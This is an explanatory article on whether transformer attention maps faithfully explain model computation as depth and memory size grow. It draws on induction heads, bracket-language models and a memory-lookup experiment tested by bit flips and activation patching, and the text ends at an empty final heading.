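# The limits of attention maps as explanations of transformers as depth and memory size grow

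## What does an attention map show, and when would it count as an explanation?

An attention map is a table of weights from a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Each row belongs to one position in the input, and its numbers show how strongly that position draws on each of the others. The weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map, which made them an obvious candidate for explaining what a model does. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models".

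In some very small models, a reader can follow the computation from the attention map. When a model has more layers or more positions to attend to, the map can lose any clear pattern even though the model still gives the right answers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector at a position rather than overwriting it.

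Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because layers interact only by reading from it and writing to it. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, which are scores for every possible next token.

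An attention block contains several parallel heads, each with its own map. The original transformer had 8 heads per block and 6 layers in each of its two halves. Vaswani and colleagues described a block as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so one can study each head separately.

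### One head, step by step

A head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Write x_j for the residual stream at position j when the head reads it. To update position i, the head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i, and for every position j a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value W_V x_j. It then scores each position by how well query and key match:

s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d

Here d is the number of components in a query or key. The division keeps scores from growing with d. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so with their d of 64 a typical dot product would be about 8 in size. They suspected that values this large push the next step into a region where gradients are tiny and learning slows.

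That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

In models that generate text, a position can read only from itself and from earlier positions, and all later ones get weight 0. The table of α_ij for one head and one input is the attention map. The head then uses the weights to mix what it copies from each position, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

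output_i = Σ_j α_ij W_O W_V x_j

In these formulas, the head does two separate jobs. The QK circuit, made of W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, made of W_O and W_V, determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention map, then run again with those maps frozen. In a model without MLPs (and ignoring normalisation steps), the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. This is probably the best theoretical case for looking at maps, since all the non-linearity in such a model is in the maps. It no longer holds once the model has MLPs, as practically every language model in use does.

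For example, suppose there are three positions, d = 4, and position 3 attends to all three. Its query is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the three keys are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The fifth column shows the vectors the OV circuit produces from these positions, cut down to two components.

| Position | q·k | Score (q·k / 2) | Weight α | Copied vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
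| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.45) |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) | (0.24, 0.24) |

The head adds (0.91, 0.69) to the residual stream at position 3. The map contains only the weight column of this table. Suppose another head has the same queries and keys, but its OV circuit copies (0, 50) from position 2. Its map is identical, yet the second component of its output is about 4.7 instead of 0.69, and nearly all of that comes from the position with the least weight. This gap between map and output follows from the arithmetic, but how much it matters in trained models has long been disputed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) also warns that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply.

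An attention map leaves out more than the values. Ferrando and colleagues write the final logits as a sum of direct contributions, with one term for each head in each layer, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. A text-generating model with 6 layers of 8 heads therefore has 48 head terms, 6 MLP terms and 1 token term, and one map gives the weights inside just one of those 55 terms. The map also leaves out the residual connection. In the example, position 3's attention weight on itself is only 0.24, but the residual connection passes its full vector to the next layer regardless of the attention weights.

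### Sharp rows and diffuse rows

Attention is diffuse when a row's weight lies on many positions instead of a few. The usual measure is attention entropy:

H_i = −Σ_j α_ij log α_ij

The entropy of an attention row is 0 when all the weight sits on one position and reaches its maximum, log N, when the weight is uniform over N positions. With natural logarithms, a sharp row of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has entropy 0.11, and a uniform row over three positions has log 3, or 1.10. The row in the worked example has entropy 0.83, so it is closer to uniform than you might expect from its largest weight. *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026) uses entropy on images, where low values tend to mark the patches that belong to the foreground.

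The maximum entropy of an attention row is log N, so it rises with the number of positions N, from 2.08 for 8 positions to 6.93 for 1,024. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, divides entropy by log N by default, which puts every row on a scale from 0 to 1. However, raw and normalised entropy can change in opposite directions. For example, if a head always puts half its weight on the correct position and spreads the other half evenly over the rest, going from 8 positions to 1,024 raises its raw entropy from 1.67 to 4.16 but lowers its normalised entropy from 0.80 to 0.60. The head looks more diffuse by the first measure and less diffuse by the second, although its weight on the correct position has not changed.

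*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also averages the heads of a layer before it computes entropy. If two heads each put all their weight on a single position, but not the same one, each head has entropy 0 while their average has entropy 0.69. Entropy doesn't measure correctness either, since a row concentrated on the wrong position has the same entropy as a row equally concentrated on the right one.

### Memory size, depth and parameter count

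In these formulas, N is the memory size, the number of positions a model can read from. The term comes up in three settings.

*Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* (2026) describes a toy task in which the model receives a string of memory bits followed by an address and has to output the bit at that address. Each bit is a cell, and memory size is the number of cells. A harder version of the task has more cells.

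For a language model, memory size is the number of tokens in the context. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (2025) puts current context windows at 100,000 to 10 million tokens and studies how attention changes as the context grows while the trained parameters stay fixed.

Memory can also consist of extra tokens that don't represent text. In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) put m trainable memory tokens in front of n input tokens, so each position reads from n + m tokens. On German–English translation, 20 memory tokens raised a 6-layer model's BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) from 24.65 to 25.58. Removing them from the trained model lowered the score to 3.87, and using 30 instead of 20 lowered it to 7.51. A model can therefore depend heavily on the memory size it trained with, and adding positions can hurt it even if they carry no text.

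Depth is the number of layers. Each head in each layer has its own map, so a deeper model has more maps, while a larger memory makes the rows of every map longer. Widening the model's vectors raises its parameter count, the number of learned values, without changing depth or memory size.

In one recent model, depth and memory size can vary with almost no change in the number of parameters. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a single block of 3.2 million parameters on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The model applies the block up to 18 times and has 0 to 64 memory tokens. Without memory tokens it solved 2.5% of the puzzles, and with 8 it solved 57.4%. With 64, two of three training runs did about as well and the third collapsed to 4.5%, which Sapunov attributes to dilution of attention. Depth and memory also traded off against each other. Under a penalty for extra passes,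 the average number of passes fell from 11.6 with 8 memory tokens to 8.3 with 64, while accuracy fell from 57% to 55%. That comparison rests on one training run per setting, so the small loss of accuracy may be noise. The trade-off is still a reason to be wary of experiments that change memory and depth together and credit the result to one of them.

Attention maps have more basic problems in the largest models. K3, which Kimi introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens, which Kimi kept in its successor, K3.1 Pro. A full map for one head at that length has a trillion entries, about half of them zero. Most of K3's attention layers don't produce such a map, because three in four use Kimi Delta Attention. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes how these layers keep a running matrix. For each new token, a layer fades different parts of the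 matrix at different rates, predicts the token's value from its key, and writes in a correction for the error. Later tokens read from this matrix, so the layer never computes a softmax row over earlier positions. Ordinary attention maps therefore cover at most the remaining quarter of the attention layers.

### What an explanation has to do

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An attention map with a bright spot where a person would expect one may be plausible without being faithful. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

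People cannot tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one by looking. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. So human approval and better human performance are not evidence of faithfulness, and neither is the tidiness of an attention map.

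An attention map counts as an explanation if it correctly predicts how the model behaves. A heat map ranks parts of the input by importance, and this ranking can be tested by erasing parts of the input. Erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the output, while erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) require more generally that a faithful explanation correctly predict how interventions change the model's behaviour. They see maps as a source of hypotheses for such tests. They also note that testing components one at a time can miss important ones. If two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect, so both look unimportant even though removing the pair would break the model.

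In the lookup task, if the row at the output position puts nearly all its weight on cell 5, then flipping the bit in cell 5 should flip the answer, and flipping any other bit should leave it unchanged. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Passing it shows that the model uses cell 5, but the bit could have reached the output through another head. Testing the route requires an intervention inside the model. The standard one is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes.

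It would be a mistake to require a map to pass every such test on every input, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will fail on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg consider searching for such counterexamples unproductive, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. By that standard, an attention map can be a good explanation of a two-layer model with a few memory cells and a poor one of a deeper model trained on the same task with more cells.

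## In which small models can the computation be read from the map?

Attention maps are easiest to read in attention-only models, which have no MLPs, when those models have just one or two layers. In a one-layer model, every head works directly on the token vectors. A head's map shows which earlier tokens the current token attends to, and its OV circuit is a fixed table of how much each of those tokens raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues describe such a model as a large set of rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Most of these rules copy an earlier token. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to.

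You still need the table as well as the map. If one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies depends only on the attended token, "keep". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind. The map doesn't reveal them, because it shows only "in" and "at" attending to "keep", which looks sensible.

### Induction heads

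A second layer lets one head use the output of another. In two-layer attention-only models, typically with 12 heads per layer, Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads that continue repeated text, and they called the second head in each pair an induction head.

Take the tokens K R T K. The last time K occurred, R followed it, so R is a good guess for the next token. The model arrives at it in two steps:

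1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the position before it and copies that token forward. The residual stream at R now also contains the information that the previous token was K.
2. A head in the second layer forms a query from the current token, K, and compares it with keys built from the copied information. The key at R matches, so the head attends to R, and its OV circuit raises the probability of R.

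In the earlier notation, let e_j be the vector of token j and M the first head's combined OV matrix. The second head's score then contains the term (W_Q e_i)·(W_K M e_{j−1}), which is large when token i matches token j − 1. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. Together, the two heads perform a lookup by address, much like the task with memory bits, except that the current token serves as the address.

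If a sequence of p tokens repeats, the induction head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, p − 1 positions back. This leaves a stripe on the map, parallel to the diagonal and p − 1 positions away from it. The first-layer head also leaves a stripe, but right next to the diagonal. In ordinary text, the induction stripe appears only in short pieces, where a phrase or name recurs. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

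To check this reading, Elhage and colleagues gave the model the same sequence of random tokens three times in a row. The induction heads still attended to the right places. Random tokens have no usual successors, so the heads could not have relied on which words tend to follow which. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues later used this test to define induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). By their definition, an induction head is any head that, on repeated random text, attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises that token's probability.

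Elhage and colleagues also examined the weights. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. An induction head needs two matrices of the first kind, one for matching and one for copying, and both had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head they had found. They don't regard this as proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the probability of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

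Their one ablation, an experiment that removes part of the computation, removed only V-composition, which turned out to matter little. It froze all the attention maps, which left K-composition intact because K-composition acts through the maps, so it didn't test the link between the two heads. Olsson and colleagues did remove heads. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most of these small models' learning from context as strong and causal, and the evidence for the same claim about large models as medium and correlational.

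The original account needed a correction because a bug in the code that measured composition made it respond strongly to the kind that induction requires and filter out other kinds. After the fix, two of the induction heads turned out to rely also on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The two-step explanation is still right about the main route, but it is incomplete even for this model.

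The induction head's map is easier to interpret than the first-layer head's. It shows the head attending to R when the model predicts R, which is a fair explanation of the prediction. The first-layer head's map shows only that the head attends to the previous token, whatever the text. The induction head depends completely on this first-layer head, though a reader could easily dismiss its map as a mere positional pattern. Elhage and colleagues use induction heads as an example of how attention maps can be both very informative and misleading.

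### A two-head model of indirect objects

In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the task to sequences of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a middle marker. The model then has to output the name that occurred only once. Six names give 60 possible sequences. The models have no MLPs or normalisation, and their residual stream has only 8 components.

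| Model | Accuracy | Where the middle marker attends |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | About 50% | About equally to the first two names |
| One layer, two heads | 100% | Head 0: the first two names. Head 1: the repeated name and the name that occurs once |
| Two layers, one head each | About 100% | Layer 1: the first two names. Layer 2: much like head 1 above |

Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences. The 100% score therefore covers every input, but no unseen sequences were left to test whether the model had learned a general rule.

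The one-head model's attention map explains the model's failure well. The head copies both names equally, so their logits are about the same and the model can only guess between them.

In the two-head model, the second head's attention map depends on which inputs are averaged. Averaged over all inputs, the map has half its weight on the second occurrence of the repeated name and almost a quarter on each of the first two names. This average mixes two patterns, which Adhikari separated by grouping the inputs according to which name repeats. In each group, the head attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and to the other name, but not to the first occurrence.

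Adhikari measured the direction of each head's output to find out what it contributes. The first head's output lies mostly along the sum of the two name vectors, correct + incorrect, and the second head's mostly along their difference, correct − incorrect. Adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name and doubles the correct one. Adhikari admits that this does not work perfectly, because the second head's output also points partly along the sum.

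The attention weights can't be as even as they look on the maps, where one head seems to copy both names and the other seems to pick out the right one. The answer is John for "John Mary Mary" and Mary for "Mary John John". If both heads split their weight exactly evenly between the names they attend to, each would copy John and Mary in equal amounts from the same positions in both cases. The outputs would be identical, so the model would get one of them wrong. At least one head must therefore split its weight unevenly, and its OV circuit must amplify the difference. That difference decides the answer, but it is small and easy to miss on a heat map.

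Adhikari also trained the two-head model without information about position. The attention map was then about as clear as it could be, with both heads attending mostly to the correct name, but accuracy was only about 70%.

Adhikari intervened on the route between heads only in the two-layer model. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, from its values by about 93%, and from its keys by about 27%. So this model depends mainly on Q- and V-composition, unlike an induction head. The second layer's map closely resembles that of head 1 in the one-layer model. But the second layer also reads information that the first layer has gathered at the positions it attends to, so the two similar maps belong to different computations.

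### Memory tokens

Maps over memory tokens look easy to label, because the positions have different jobs from the start. Burtsev and colleagues divided each map in the Memory Transformer into four blocks:

- Memory positions attending to the text count as writing.
- Text positions attending to memory count as reading.
- Memory positions attending to each other count as processing.
- Text positions attending to each other are ordinary attention.

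They then inspected the maps by eye. In a translation model with 10 memory tokens, writing was common in the first layers of the encoder, the half that handles the source sentence, and almost absent in the deeper ones. Processing came after writing, and reading was strongest in the middle layers of the decoder, the half that produces the translation. They called a sharp diagonal among memory positions a store operation, a blurred diagonal a fusion of neighbouring vectors, and a shifted diagonal a copy from one block of memory to another.

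No intervention tested these labels. Translation quality dropped without memory tokens, which suggests that the model relies on them, but it also fell when Burtsev and colleagues added tokens, so the drop may come partly from giving the model an input unlike those in training. Neither result shows whether a particular head stores, fuses or copies. To test that, you could replace the memory vectors with those from another sentence after the supposed writing layers and see whether the translation changes accordingly.

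Burtsev and colleagues built one variant in which the architecture enforces part of the labelling. Text positions in its encoder can attend only to memory, so any information that passes between words has to go through memory. The small translation model performed much worse with this restriction, scoring about 11 BLEU at best against 19 for an ordinary transformer.

Sapunov measured attention instead of judging it by eye. For each head in the best Sudoku model with 16 memory tokens, he calculated the share of attention from puzzle cells to memory, and from memory to the cells, on the last pass. The last row of the table below gives the baseline shares for a head that spreads its attention uniformly over all 97 positions (81 cells and 16 memory tokens).

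| Head | Cells to memory | Memory to cells | Sapunov's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 | Memory self-organisation |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.81 | Memory writer |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.26 | Constraint propagation |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.80 | Memory writer |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.55 | Memory reader |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.77 | Mixed reading and constraint |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.00 | Column constraint |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.74 | Localised constraint |
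| Uniform attention | 0.16 | 0.84 | |

The label "memory writer" has little support when measured against that baseline. In heads 1 and 3, the memory positions give the cells slightly less attention than they would if attention were uniform. Head 6 has the highest share, yet Sapunov labels it a constraint head and describes its memory tokens as passive observers. He also describes the writers as broadcasting memory to the puzzle, but the number measures the opposite direction, how much the memory positions read from the puzzle. The label "memory reader" is better supported, since head 4 gives memory about twice the uniform share.

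Sapunov compared these maps with those of a failed model, in which no head's attention to memory exceeded 0.16 and the constraint patterns were missing. The comparison links the patterns to success in general, but he didn't disable or patch individual heads to test their labels.

### Nested brackets

A Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method for processing it places each opening bracket on top of a stack and removes it when its partner arrives. The top of the stack then determines which closing bracket may come next. A transformer that worked this way would have an easily recognized attention map, with each position attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had reported maps like this.

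In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy at predicting a closing bracket, but their maps typically did not show the stack pattern. The maps also changed with the random starting weights. Across 40 sets of starting weights, the average squared difference between maps for the same string was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random maps.

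Wen and colleagues proved that even a perfect solution doesn't need the stack pattern. An untidy map therefore doesn't by itself show that a solution is flawed, although these models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets.

Their theorem assumes that the first layer gives each position a vector that depends only on its bracket's type and depth. The second head adds up what it copies from all positions, and a normalisation step then rescales the sum, so only its direction matters. Now insert more and more matched pairs into a string. They don't change which bracket may come next. If a pair's contributions added up to anything other than zero, enough pairs would swamp the rest of the sum, and the model could no longer identify the unmatched bracket. For perfect predictions at any length, the two contributions must therefore cancel:

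exp(s_open) v_open + exp(s_close) v_close = 0

Here s is a bracket's score and v is the vector the head copies from it, without the part that normalisation removes. The vectors must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of the two weights must be the same whichever position is attending. In terms of keys and queries, the condition is

(k_open − k_close)·(q − q′) = 0

for any two queries q and q′. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It doesn't require the head to favour the last unmatched bracket. They also proved the converse for a suitable construction: if the condition holds, there are value weights and an MLP that solve the task.

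For example, take the string "( [ ]" after a start marker, and suppose the head copies a from "(" and b from "[". These two heads have different maps but the same answer:

| Position | Even map | Copied vector | Uneven map | Copied vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| ( | 0.25 | a | 0.10 | a |
| [ | 0.25 | b | 0.60 | b |
| ] | 0.25 | −b | 0.20 | −3b |
| Sum | | 0.25a | | 0.10a |

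After rescaling, both sums are the same vector, which identifies "(" as the unmatched bracket. The uneven map puts most of its weight on a bracket that no longer matters. When several brackets are unmatched, all their vectors remain in the sum, and the MLP selects the deepest bracket.

Wen and colleagues showed that uniform attention in both layers is enough for the bracket task. The first layer can compute the depth by counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, with the start marker providing the scale. Every row of every attention map is then flat, whatever the brackets are. Models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform were over 99% accurate on strings like those in training.

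The result also holds for larger models because they can contain the same solution. The construction doesn't depend on the model's width, so a wider model can use it. In a deeper model, the extra layers can pass the residual stream on unchanged, with value matrices set to zero so that their heads add nothing. The maps in those layers can then show any pattern, including a perfect stack, without affecting the output.

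This proves that such solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training usually finds them, and Wen and colleagues say interpretable maps can still emerge. Restricting the model can also make maps more consistent. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output to one simple encoding of type and depth, the variation between training runs fell from above 2 to 0.24. However, most maps across the encodings they tried were still not stack-like.

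They also found attention maps that were clear but misleading. They trained a four-layer model to copy bracket strings, which it did with over 96% accuracy. One layer attended to closing brackets, which has nothing to do with copying. The model didn't need attention for this task, since the residual connection carries each token to the output at its own position.

The bracket models have two layers with one head each, like Adhikari's two-layer model, so small size does not guarantee that the computation can be read from the map. The MLPs are probably part of the reason. An attention-only model has to select between positions through its attention weights, whereas in a bracket model the head can copy a mixture of everything and the MLP can do the selection afterward.

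## What happened when a model that looks up memory cells was given a larger memory?

Alex Towell, a doctoral student in computer science at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville according to his *About* page, trained small transformers to look up the memory bit at a given address. With a small memory, he could see the lookup on the attention map. With a larger one, the map mostly stopped showing it, although the model still gave the right answers.

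Towell described the work in two blog posts in June 2026, *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* and *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, and covers it in more detail in chapters 6 and 7 of his monograph, *Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*. It is a teaching project, and in *A Network Computes Numbers. The Loss Decides What They Mean* (2026), which opens the series, he says he wrote the code library in plain Python so that people could read it, even though that made it slower. The two posts on the lookup task don't give memory sizes, model widths, training budgets or numbers of runs, so the eight-cell example below is only an illustration.

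### What stops a single layer

Suppose cells 0 to 7 contain 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 and the address is 1 0 1. That is 5 in binary, and cell 5 contains 0, so the answer is 0. The model gives its answer at the last position. A one-layer model computes that position's query only from the token there, which holds at most one address bit. The other address bits are at other positions, so they can't affect how the last position scores the memory cells.

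Towell calls this a structural problem rather than one of capacity. But size does come into it, as you can see by splitting a head's output into the parts that come from the memory and from the address:

output = (A_mem + A_addr) / (Z_mem + Z_addr)

Each A is a sum of copied vectors, weighted by exp(score), and each Z is the sum of those weights. For a given last token, A_mem and Z_mem don't depend on which cell the address points to. The head therefore has to pack the whole memory into these few numbers so that the MLP can later pick out any one bit. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses this kind of argument to bound what one layer can do. With H heads of d components each, at p bits of precision per component, the layer passes on roughly H·d·p bits at most, while a memory of M cells contains M bits.

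Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, prove a similar limit that holds even with unlimited precision. In one version of their task, the address comes first, as a single token, and the model answers at a blank last token. A single layer whose size grows more slowly than any power of the memory size must fail at this version once the memory is large enough. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, similarly show that a one-layer model would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve an induction task.

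A large enough layer can do the lookup. It needs an attention head for each cell and each address bit, with each head always attending to the position of its assigned cell or bit, and an MLP with one unit per cell that checks whether the address matches. Eleven heads are enough for the eight-cell example. Their maps would be perfectly sharp but identical for every address, so none would show which cell determines the answer. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that even without an MLP, a single layer with 2^n heads can compute any function of n bits, which means at most 2,048 heads for eight memory bits and three address bits.

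Small one-layer models do fail in practice. Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained some with two heads and a width of 16, again with the address first. The last column of the table below gives the expected accuracy of ignoring the address and guessing whichever bit is more common in the memory. For n random bits, that accuracy is 1/2 + C(n, n/2)/2^(n+1).

| Memory cells | One-layer model | Guessing the more common bit |
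|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76% | 64% |
| 16 | 64% | 60% |
| 32 | 58% | 57% |
| 64 | 56% | 55% |

With 32 or more cells, the trained models hardly beat this guess. The limit on bits can't explain that by itself, because two heads with 8 components each, at 32 bits per number, could carry about 500 bits. The small MLP would also have had to decode those bits, and training would have had to find a way to do this.

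None of this applies if the last token contains the whole address. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, give a one-layer solution for that case, in which the last position scores position j as follows when the address is k:

s_j = 4γkj − 2γj² = 2γk² − 2γ(j − k)²

The score peaks at j = k, and a larger γ makes the peak sharper. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives another one-layer solution, whose width grows only logarithmically with the memory size. So for the same lookup, whether one layer is enough depends on how the model receives the address.

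### How two layers do the lookup

In the two-layer model that Towell trained, the first layer gathers the address bits in one place, and the second uses that address as its query to fetch the bit stored there. In the attention map, the relevant head's row for the output position has almost all its weight on the addressed cell.

One head per layer would be enough for this. For the address 1 0 1, the first head could attend to the three address bits with weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 and output their weighted sum, 5/7, which encodes the address as a single number. The second head could then use the scoring rule of Dooley and colleagues with k = 5. If γ is 2, cell 5 gets about 96% of the weight, and cells 4 and 6 get most of the rest.

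In this example, only the second head's map shows which cell the model uses. The first head's weights stay the same for every address, much like those of the previous-token head in an induction circuit. A reader who knows the task can still see how the two maps fit together.

### A larger memory and a third layer

Towell found that a two-layer model failed to learn the task once the memory reached a certain size. Its accuracy stayed slightly above the 50% expected by chance for a single bit, and neither a wider model nor longer training helped. When he added a third layer, keeping the width and training budget fixed, the model solved the task. His explanation is that a larger memory needs a more fully assembled query than two layers can build.

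Two layers can build that query, though. The solution with one head per layer works for any memory size if the model's numbers are precise enough. So the two-layer models probably failed because training didn't find a solution. Towell allows for this kind of failure in *Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*, which distinguishes what an architecture permits from what gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds.

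Kozachinskiy and colleagues have evidence that a lot can depend on the details of training. With 64 cells and the address first, nine of their ten two-layer softmax models reached perfect accuracy on the test examples, although each had only 6,753 parameters. The tenth, which looks much like Towell's stuck models, never got above 59%, even though it differed from four of the successful models only in its random seed.

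How a model represents positions mattered even more. Kozachinskiy and colleagues compared several position encodings across nine configurations, some of which weren't softmax transformers. With 64 cells, 26 of 27 runs succeeded when the encoding contained a position's number and its square, but only 8 of 27 did when the model had to learn a vector for each position. The scoring rule of Dooley and colleagues also uses the number and its square.

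These experiments make it hard to treat Towell's result as a general law about depth. They don't refute it, because their models received the address as one number and never had to combine separate bits. With another position encoding or more random seeds, two layers might have been enough for his larger memory too. A third layer may also just make a good solution easier to find during training.

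### The flip test

In *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, Towell tested the three-layer model by flipping one memory bit at a time. The answer followed the new value about 99.5% of the time when he flipped the addressed bit, and changed about 0.5% of the time when he flipped any other bit.

This is strong evidence that the model does the lookup. A model that guessed the more common bit would do much worse, because flipping the addressed bit would rarely change which bit is more common. Towell describes the model as reading only the addressed cell, which is a little too strong. The 0.5% rate applies to each of the other cells, so with 64 cells, about one cell would wrongly affect the answer for every three inputs, on average. These errors may be concentrated in a few inputs on which the model is unsure, but we can't tell from the overall rate.

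The attention map makes the same model look much weaker. Towell found that, for most addresses, the final query's attention barely concentrated on the correct cell. He gives two reasons: the attention weights leave out the values, and the work is spread over several heads and layers.

It would help to know how small the weights on the correct cell were. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 64 cells, each gets about 1.6%. A cell with 10% would have about six times that share, but could still look faint on a heat map whose colours run from 0 to 1. The phrase "for most addresses" also means the lookup may still be visible for some addresses, which a map averaged over all addresses could hide.

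### Following the bit through the layers

Towell then used activation patching to find where the model carries the addressed bit. He ran the model on a clean input and again with the addressed bit flipped. He copied the clean run's residual stream into the second run, one layer and position at a time, and checked whether this restored the clean answer. By this test, the bit moved from the addressed cell towards the output position over successive layers, a route he couldn't see in the attention maps.

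Part of this result follows from the set-up. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the addressed cell, so restoring that position must restore the answer. After the last layer, the model reads its answer from the output position alone, so restoring that position must also work. Any model that responds to the flipped bit would pass both checks. The informative details are which layer moves the bit and whether it passes through other positions on the way, but Towell doesn't give them in the post. Patching the whole residual stream also can't identify the heads involved, because every head in a layer adds its output to the same vector.

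Towell also reports two explanations that the data refuted. He first thought that one particular layer refined a lookup that earlier layers had begun. He then thought that the heads divided the addresses among themselves, which would have explained the faint maps because each head would have had a sharp map for its own addresses and contributed little for the rest. His remaining, less tidy explanation is that the extra depth lets the model assemble the query in several stages and that the lookup itself is distributed.

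The patching experiment supports only part of that account. Both of its runs use the same address, so it traces the memory bit but doesn't show how the model assembles the query. To study the query, you could instead patch between two runs whose addresses differ in one bit and point to cells with different values.

### Memory or depth?

Towell's readable and unreadable maps come from models that differ in both memory size and depth:

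| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Small memory | Solves the task, readable map | No result in the posts |
| Larger memory | Slightly above chance | Solves the task, map mostly unreadable |

The larger memory may have made the map unreadable by giving softmax more cells to spread its weight over. The third layer may also have made it unreadable, by giving the model more ways to divide the work, or both changes may have been needed. The two-layer model with the larger memory can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it didn't learn the lookup that its map would need to show.

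The most useful additional experiment would be to train a three-layer model on the small memory. If its map were hard to read, an extra layer would be enough to hide the lookup. If the map stayed clear, the larger memory would have to be at least part of the cause. Another experiment could increase the memory to the largest size that two-layer models can still learn and check whether their maps become harder to read along the way. One could also try to get a two-layer model to solve the larger task by using the position encoding that worked best for Kozachinskiy and colleagues.

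Each of these comparisons needs several training runs with the same width and number of heads. A model trained on a larger memory is a new model and may have learned a different method. The two-layer models that Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained on 64 cells scored only 50 to 52% when tested on 32 or 128 cells, partly because their position encoding was tied to the training length. Measuring the attention weight on the correct cell in every head and layer would also be important, because a deeper model might do its lookup before the last layer.

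A larger memory also needs a longer address. Going from 8 cells to 64 raises the number of address bits from 3 to 6, so the model has to gather more bits and search more positions. One could separate these effects by keeping the three-bit address and adding 56 cells that no address points to. If the attention map still became diffuse, the extra positions would be enough to explain it.

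## How can a heavily attended position matter little and a lightly attended one matter much?

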